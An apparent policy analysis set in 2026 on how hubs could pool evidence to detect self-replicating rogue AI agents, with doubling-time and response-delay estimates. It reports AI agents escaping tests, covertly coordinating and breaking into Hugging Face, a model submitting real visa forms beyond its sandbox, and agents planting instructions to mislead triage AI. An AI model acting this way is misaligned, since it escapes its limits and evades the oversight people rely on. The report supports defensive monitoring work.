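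In December 1999, by contrast, the government shared information widely. People were already nervous about computer failures at the turn of the millennium when Jordan arrested 16 terrorists and a US customs agent caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border. Local police and airport managers received information they had not seen before, and the public called FBI offices with tips. The Commission thought it mattered that everyone knew a real person had been caught. Something similar happened in September 2026, when the published DseWiki posts gave volunteers specific names and phrases to look for, and they soon found more sites.

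Fixing individual faults might still not have stopped the attacks. Hazmi and Mihdhar were not pilots, and al Qaeda found ways around the exclusion of other recruits, so the Commission doubted that a watchlist alone would have been enough. Falkenrath (2004) admired the history of the plot in *The 9/11 Commission Report* but argued that the report's recommendations did not follow from it. The new center failed five years after Congress created it, which makes his doubt more credible. The objection about hindsight mostly undermines the claim that analysts should have predicted the attack, but it does much less to excuse an agency that loses track of a suspect and tells nobody. Fischhoff himself wrote that it was unfair to blame people for errors made in fallible systems without doing something to improve those systems.

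### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

All three kinds of failure had already occurred with AI agents by late 2026. The DseWiki moderator saw the agents' posts among the ordinary spam. Responders at OpenAI knew in June that agents were using a server as a message board, but did not tell the people in charge of the July outage. The traces on urlquery.net were public for months before anyone connected them to a known group.

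Software should help more with AI agents than it did with terrorists. NCTC officials told the Senate committee that they depended on analysts' memories to link reports across databases. Programs can already compare millions of server logs and payment records, and Hugging Face's AI agents went through an attack log in hours. Faster analysis would have been useful in the Detroit case, where the reports were available but the searches were poor. It would not have helped at the New York meeting, where the CIA analyst knew the facts and did not mention them.

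Investigators would also have more chances to detect a rogue population, because it would keep leaving records for as long as it lasted. The hijackers only had to avoid attention until the morning of the attacks.

In other respects the agencies had an easier task than anyone looking for a rogue AI population. They had a known enemy, and two of the suspects, Hazmi and Mihdhar, used their real names in the United States. They could also judge from past attacks how common such plots were. Blum and Paté-Cornell's *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* starts from prior probabilities of this kind, but nobody can derive them from past cases for a rogue population. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who denied every prediction of war from 1903 to 1950 and supposedly said, "I was only wrong twice." An official who had dismissed every report of a self-sustaining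 rogue population up to December 2026 would have no publicly confirmed errors, but would be no better prepared for the first real one.

A larger difference is who holds the evidence. In all three cases, government agencies held most of the important evidence, so Congress could create a center and give it access to their databases. Private companies would hold most of the evidence of a rogue population, which Congress could not pool as easily.

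Nobody is clearly responsible for answering the question, either. A law named NCTC the government's primary organization for analyzing terrorism, and it still did not think that following every lead was its job. No comparable law makes anyone responsible for rogue AI agents. A cloud provider that found forty suspicious accounts could tell the national CERT, the police and the AI developer whose model the accounts used, and each could reasonably assume that one of the others was looking into it.

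## Proposed hubs for AI warning signs and whether they would be fast enough

Several hubs could bring these warning signs together, but most are still plans. As of early December 2026, none is publicly known to combine records about rogue agents from cloud providers, payment firms, AI developers and CERTs. Companies still decide what, when and how to report after an AI system breaks out of its limits (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

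### The White House task force

On October 4, President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a new group on AI. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its job includes coordinating the government's dealings with AI firms, critical infrastructure operators and civil society groups, as Geller reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026).

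An incident at Anthropic soon gave the task force a reason to ask for reports. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form during a test. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic disclosed the episode in October. The department would have had trouble recognizing an AI from these records alone, since people submit incomplete forms too.

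The task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of designing a system for doing so. The system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards), according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The 120 days began on October 15, when the task force adopted its charter, and end on February 12, 2027.

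No binding rule supports the demand so far. In September, AI executives signed a voluntary accord that Trump has called "morally binding." On November 12, the task force discussed national standards for developers' incident reports and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, describes these as possible approaches and gives no date for a decision.

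The task force has also left out CISA, the agency that normally works with infrastructure operators on cybersecurity. Experts told Geller that the group could stumble without it (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). CISA still does some related work. Hoefer notes that the day after the task force's first meeting, CISA joined NIST and the National Security Agency in publishing voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training.

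### An ISAC for AI, or the ones that exist

The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC, which would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. Cybersecurity Dive reported that AI companies would probably use it to share threat information and brief the government, which could then warn other businesses. Three federal bodies were supposed to set it up: the Department of Homeland Security, the White House's cyber office and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main AI testing body.

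In February 2026 a CISA official, Nick Andersen, said a draft memo was still going through the government and that he knew of no launch date for the center. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* adds that officials were weighing how to divide leadership between government and industry. Nobody has publicly announced a launch since. Members' protection from lawsuits would depend largely on the 2015 information-sharing act, whose renewal is uncertain.

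IT-ISAC, the sharing group for information technology companies, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that a new body is unnecessary. It notes that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that no one has created an ISAC for phishing. It says existing groups already discuss AI threats, have trusted ways to exchange sensitive information with the government, and know their own industries. Officials who have information about AI threats can, in its view, share it through these groups today.

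The group has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its practical argument is stronger after more than 16 months without an AI-ISAC. Its comparison with phishing works less well for rogue agents, because nobody is using them as a tool. The evidence would also be spread across industries, so a bank's ISAC and a technology ISAC could each hold half of it, and someone would still have to compare the halves.

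A more modest channel already exists. In January 2025 the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which CISA and companies plan cyber defense together, issued a playbook on AI incidents. According to CISA, it explains how partners can voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, which legal protections apply, and what the agency will do with a report. The playbook is better suited to attacks on AI systems than to attacks that AI systems carry out.

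Other federal plans would help only indirectly. A June 2026 executive order called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse and a voluntary framework for developers to consult the government before releasing models, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. The Treasury Department leads the clearinghouse. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that it covers software flaws and their repair. Sightings of agents would therefore fall outside it.

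ANCHOR-CI, the new federal council for meetings with infrastructure companies, could bring the right people together, but its charter omits liability protections that companies valued in the old council (Health-ISAC, *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*). *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, August 2026) covers a proposal to give the AI industry that status, with CISA as its lead agency. This would settle which agency AI companies should call, but it wouldn't give that agency payment or cloud records.

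### Groups run by AI companies

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that several leading AI developers created to work on safety. In March 2025 it announced that all its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in advanced models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. Membership is voluntary and the exchanges are confidential. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified on AI security before a House subcommittee in June 2026 (Hendrix, 2026: *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

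Three of those six companies also run the largest cloud services, so the Forum could give access to two of the most important kinds of record. But its agreement covers flaws and capabilities in models, and may not allow a cloud abuse team to share a customer's billing history. The Forum also has no banks, CERTs or small hosting companies as members.

The Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, would be much broader. More than 120 technology organizations in an alliance led by the chipmaker NVIDIA proposed it on August 4, as Muncaster reported in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026). Members would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses, promptly notify any organization affected, and jointly review what went wrong. No single company could control the findings. SAFE would work within existing laws and contracts and not assign blame.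 In August its backers were still inviting others to help write the guidelines.

Near misses are the most promising part. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Muncaster that an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news, but other companies running similar systems need to know about its behavior. He also said that an agent's misbehavior often leaves "no signature to match and no fix to deploy." A hub could warn people about such behavior but could not always give them something to block.

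Developers also need to combine reports internally. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for staff to report safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). If the process works, responders, who in July missed what their colleagues already knew, should be less likely to do so again.

### Fusion centers and an independent monitor

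*After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes making the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) the federal hub for combining information about AI risks. ODNI would contribute classified intelligence, and CAISI would collect reports from companies and outside testers. Together they would send agencies and companies warnings at suitable classification levels. The White House could assign ODNI this role itself, but the memo also recommends that Congress establish CAISI in law and give it at least $84 million a year.

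The memo separately proposes an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, in which major model and cloud providers would detect and disrupt agents that carry out cyberattacks. Of all these designs, it is the closest to what is needed to find a rogue population, because its members would hold both the prompts and the server records, and could suspend accounts. The government has partly moved in the memo's direction, since the head of ODNI now chairs the task force, but the Pentagon's Michael is responsible for collecting companies' reports.

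In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for an AI Threat Fusion Center that would link the government with frontier AI companies. Her example is a dispute in which the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on June 12. Access returned on June 30 after the two sides reached an agreement. She calls this a "pickup game," with both sides inventing the rules as they went. Her main concern is people who would misuse AI, especially to make biological weapons. Much of the information about such people is classified, so companies can't easily learn whom to look for.

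Bollinger and colleagues want an international monitor that is independent of both AI companies and national security agencies. Governments, AI safety institutes, universities, civil society groups and individual investigators would contribute. They would work mainly from public evidence, such as code repositories, internet address records and developer forums. Bollinger and colleagues compare this approach to networks that track disease outbreaks and to the way the International Atomic Energy Agency uses public information alongside inspections. Charitable funding could pay for the monitor immediately.

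The monitor would have no legal power to demand records. AI safety institutes could act as intermediaries because some, such as the UK's, already test companies' models before release, but they depend on the companies' goodwill. Bollinger and colleagues also limit the monitor to watching and warning, and leave the response to others, because they worry that a body that did both would do neither well. This separation would slow the response, since the monitor would have to persuade a cloud provider to act on evidence the provider had not seen before.

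### What designs for human attackers would have to change

The IAPS memo, Hersman's center, the JCDC playbook and most ISACs assume that a person or government is behind an attack. Intelligence agencies can ask who the attacker is, what they want and whom they work with. These questions have no useful answers for a population of AI agents with no operator, and an analyst might keep a case open for weeks looking for the person responsible.

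Such a hub would need a category for activity with no known operator, so that members could report it without naming a suspect. It would also have to collect different details, such as which model the agents use, how they pay and whether their number is growing. Because indictments and sanctions are no use against software, the hub would need to work mostly with companies that can suspend accounts.

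American law also strictly limits what intelligence agencies such as ODNI may collect about people in the United States, and most customers in an American cloud provider's records would be ordinary people and firms. A civilian hub could probably receive those records more easily. It would have less access to classified information, but that access matters less if no foreign government is involved.

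SAFE, Michael's reporting system and Bollinger and colleagues' monitor are better suited to AI systems that misbehave without instructions. But SAFE and Michael's system rely on the developer or operator to file the report. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that open models and the agents built on them urgently need independent incident reporting. People had downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. If an agent built on an open model lost its operator, no company would have an obvious duty to report it.

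### What each hub would have received in July 2026

The Hugging Face break-in is a rough test of whether the hubs would be fast enough. The dates in the table are estimates of when each hub could first have received useful information if it had been running normally that month and its members had followed its rules.

| Hub | Likely first evidence | Date | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | OpenAI's near misses: the scanning, then the outage | June 27 or July 5 | No reason yet to warn Hugging Face |
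| Michael's reporting system | Signs of an intruder on OpenAI's server | July 5 | Hugging Face's logs |
| Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange | The same signs | July 5 | Hugging Face and Modal, if too small to be members |
| Treasury clearinghouse | The flaw in JFrog's software | July 6 | Any sign that agents were involved |
| AI-ISAC, existing ISAC or JCDC | Hugging Face's indicators | July 13 to 16 | OpenAI's logs, unless it searched them |
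| Independent monitor | Hugging Face's public disclosure | July 16 | All private records |
| Frontier Model Forum | OpenAI's account of its agents | July 5 to 20 | Hugging Face, which was not a member in 2025 |
| Hersman's center | OpenAI's account of its agents | July 20 | A human attacker for it to investigate |

Only OpenAI's own alerts came early enough to prevent the break-in on July 11. A hub that accepted reports of near misses could have had six days' warning from the July 5 alert, or two weeks' from the June 27 one. But OpenAI's staff had judged the June scanning safe enough to let the test continue, so the July 5 alert is the more realistic starting point. Even then, nobody knew that Hugging Face would be the target. SAFE could have advised OpenAI to pause its tests, which would have prevented the break-in, but OpenAI could have done that without a hub's advice.

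The hubs that would have heard from Hugging Face could have helped, but too late to protect it. If the agents' logs that Hugging Face's staff recovered contained the name of OpenAI's server, and OpenAI automatically checked shared indicators against its own machines, the companies could have made the link up to a week before July 20. That would have been in time to stop the tests before other agents regained control of the server on July 19.

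According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify authorities in the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

The independent monitor does poorly in this test because the important evidence was private. It would have had a much better chance with DseWiki, where anyone could read the agents' posts from May onward. The volunteers who searched the web in September were doing the same kind of work as the monitor, on a small scale and without funding.

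### A time budget

Suppose a rogue population doubles every three days, so that after t days it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/3). The earlier estimates of detection delay were 18.9 days for one cloud provider's data and 4.7 days for four pooled streams. After an alarm, people still have to find the accounts and decide what to do. Seven days is a plausible allowance for that, since seven days passed between Hugging Face shutting the agents out and the companies making the link.

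| Delay before anyone acts | Doubling every day | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 days (pooled data, immediate action) | 26-fold | 3-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 11.7 days (pooled data, 7 days of handling) | 3,300-fold | 15-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 18.9 days (one provider, immediate action) | 490,000-fold | 79-fold | 3.7-fold |
| 25.9 days (one provider, 7 days of handling) | 63 million-fold | 400-fold | 6-fold |

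With a three-day doubling time, the forty agents in the invented case would grow to about 120 if people acted as soon as the pooled data triggered an alarm, or about 600 if handling the alarm took a week. If people had only one provider's data, there would be about 3,200 agents even if they acted immediately. With a ten-day doubling time, there would be only about 240 agents even with the slowest response. With a one-day doubling time, the numbers in the lower rows are unrealistic because the agents would run out of machines to use, but any response that took weeks would clearly be too late.

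Companies would also have to keep removing agents. To stop a population that doubles every three days from growing, they would have to remove about 21% of the agents every day, or about 120 if there are 600 agents and 650 if there are 3,200. The daily share would be half for a population that doubles every day and about 7% for one that doubles every ten days.

#### Which doubling times are plausible

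Nobody has measured a rogue population's doubling time. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to double over days, which fits the middle column best, but their tests were too simplified to show much about how fast it would copy itself against real defenses.

In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. Matias and Zhang consider this more worrying than the agents' escape from OpenAI's tests. Such a worm could spread even among devices that don't all have the same flaw.

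Ordinary worms have spread much faster than the growth rates in any column of the table. When Conficker appeared, SRI recorded a rise in infected computers that implies a doubling time of less than three hours. An agent that brings its own model would probably spread more slowly than Conficker, which was a small program, because it has to copy several gigabytes and find a machine that can run the model. Agents that use a hosted model have much less to copy, and their growth might depend more on how quickly they can obtain accounts and money.

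#### Why handling matters more than the table suggests

The table probably exaggerates the harm from slow detection. Its delays of 4.7 and 18.9 days assume that rogue agents open two extra accounts an hour at a constant rate. If that rate doubled every three days along with the population, the evidence would reach the same threshold in about five days for one cloud provider and two and a half for four pooled streams. The population would have grown about threefold in the first case and 1.8-fold in the second.

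Pooling would therefore still help, but by less than the difference between 79-fold and threefold growth. This correction holds only if new agents keep leaving records with the same companies. If the agents moved onto household devices, the cloud provider's total might not rise at all.

Faster detection would not shorten the time spent handling an alarm. An agent population that doubles every three days grows about fivefold during a week of handling, whether the alarm came on day two or day nineteen.

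### Ways to shorten the handling

The week could divide roughly as follows. The figures are invented, but they show which kinds of preparation would save the most time.

| Task | Unprepared | Prepared | What saves the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reads the alarm | 1 day | 2 hours | AI triage, staff on call |
| The hub finds the right person at each institution | 1 day | 1 hour | Named contacts |
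| Lawyers approve the exchange | 2 days | 1 hour | Agreed questions |
| Institutions search their records | 1 day | 2 hours | Automatic queries |
| The hub weighs the answers | 1 day | 12 hours | AI triage, exercises |
| A company suspends or limits the accounts | 1 day | 6 hours | Authority to act early |
| Total | 7 days | 1 day | |

If the alarm comes after 4.7 days, cutting handling time from seven days to one reduces the population's total growth from 15-fold to 3.7-fold at a three-day doubling time. If the population doubled every day, it would still grow 52-fold.

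#### Contacts and questions agreed in advance

The cheapest improvement would be for each company to name a contact for suspected agent activity. Such contacts might have made the link when OpenAI called Hugging Face on July 17. Keeping one person available at all hours takes a staff of about five, so most companies would add the job to an existing security shift. Small website owners could not afford even that. The contacts would also need a secure way to identify one another, because someone impersonating the hub could trick a cloud provider into suspending an innocent customer.

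Institutions could approve a short list of questions in advance so that their lawyers don't have to start over each time. The list might include whether an account used a given address at a given time, whether it is still active, and whether other accounts share its card. For July, the most useful question would have been whether either company recognized a machine name in the intruder's logs. No fixed list can cover every clue, though. Few people would have thought to ask about page titles that start with "zz." The lawyers may also want to review the list if the 2015 act lapses again.

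#### Automatic queries

Software could answer many of these questions without waiting for an employee. The hub would send an indicator to each institution, whose system would search its records and report only matches. Suppose the hub sends 500 indicators a day to each of 20 institutions, and each indicator has a one in 1,000 chance of matching an innocent customer at any one institution. The hub would get about ten false matches a day, which one analyst could check. If the chance were one in 100, perhaps because many indicators were IP addresses shared by hundreds of users, the hub would get 100 a day.

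Automatic queries also make it easy to search for people who have nothing to do with AI agents. Each institution would have to limit the number of queries, log them and have someone outside the hub inspect the log. These controls would take some staff time, but they needn't slow down an urgent search.

#### AI triage

Bollinger and colleagues think AI triage is unavoidable because human investigations take hours, days or weeks, and an agent could spread much faster. They would have AI make the first pass through the data and people judge what it flags. They also say AI might favor defenders in the long run, since some traces may be impossible to hide completely from a good enough analyst. That is still a hypothesis, but Hugging Face's experience with its own logs supports the weaker claim that AI saves time.

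A person who approves everything the AI recommends adds little protection. Bollinger and colleagues cite reports of military officers who approved AI-assisted targeting decisions in as little as 20 seconds. An analyst with 400 flags to check in an eight-hour shift would have 72 seconds for each, which isn't enough to read a customer's history. The hub would have to hire more analysts or flag fewer cases and so miss more agents.

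Rogue agents could also mislead the AI doing the triage by writing instructions into their logs and posts, which it would read. A second model from a different developer could check a sample of the first model's decisions, though the two might share some weaknesses.

#### Exercises

The JCDC has held tabletop exercises, in which officials and companies talk through an imaginary AI incident. The aims listed in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* include finding opportunities to share information and testing how companies respond to a multi-stage incident. Participants need little more than a few days of staff time, and they can discover that a contact has left the company or that nobody knows who is allowed to approve a suspension.

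A tabletop exercise can't test whether anyone would notice the agents. Live trials with authorized agents could, but they would cost more and might cause accidents. Frequent tests also give people an innocent explanation for a real alarm, as OpenAI's test run seems to have done in June. A hub that ran live exercises would need a confidential list of them so it could tell a member within minutes whether an alarm was part of one.

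#### Acting on a provisional picture

Cloud providers can usually suspend a suspicious customer under their own contracts, so they wouldn't necessarily need new legal powers. They would need to decide in advance how sure a hub has to be before they act. In the example with four signals, the chance that the customer was a rogue agent was 38% before the CERT's complaint and 75% after it. A provider that suspended every such customer at 38% would wrongly suspend about 16 customers for every ten rogue agents it suspended, compared with about three at 75%. But if the complaint took six days to arrive, a population that doubled every three days would have quadrupled by then.

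Milder measures make that choice easier. At a 2% chance, the provider could preserve its logs without affecting the customer. At 38%, it could stop the account from renting more servers and ask for proof that a person is responsible for it. Full suspension could wait for 75%. Even a restriction short of suspension could do harm, because a legitimate startup might miss a deadline, and a rogue population that noticed the restriction could abandon its other accounts before anyone found them. Acting on all the known accounts at once would reduce the second risk but take longer to organize.

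Rosen and Covino propose something similar for foreign AI programs, with warning signs tied to responses officials have chosen in advance. Their memo also suggests an emergency council of outside experts that would meet once an AI incident crossed a set level of severity. The council would suit a crisis that everyone had recognized, but it would probably meet too late to help with forty quiet agents.

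### The hub as a target

A hub that collected these records would hold a list of suspects, the methods for finding them and the private details of many innocent customers. Bollinger and colleagues warn that human attackers would want this information, and that an advanced AI system might treat the monitor as a threat to its own survival. An intruder could learn which accounts were under suspicion, delete reports, or add false ones to get innocent customers suspended and keep analysts busy.

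Leaving most records with the institutions would limit the damage. The hub could query them, delete the answers after a few days and keep only the cases it was still investigating. Automatic queries would add little delay, but analysts would lose old records they might need to recognize a slow-growing population months later.

Secrecy is another way to protect the hub, and ODNI has the most experience with it. Classified systems are harder to break into, and outsiders would learn less about how the hub finds agents. But many of the people who would have to act, such as an abuse analyst at a small hosting company, have no security clearance. Somebody would have to write an unclassified version of each warning for them and get it approved. If that took three days, a population that doubles every three days would be twice as large by the time the warning arrived.
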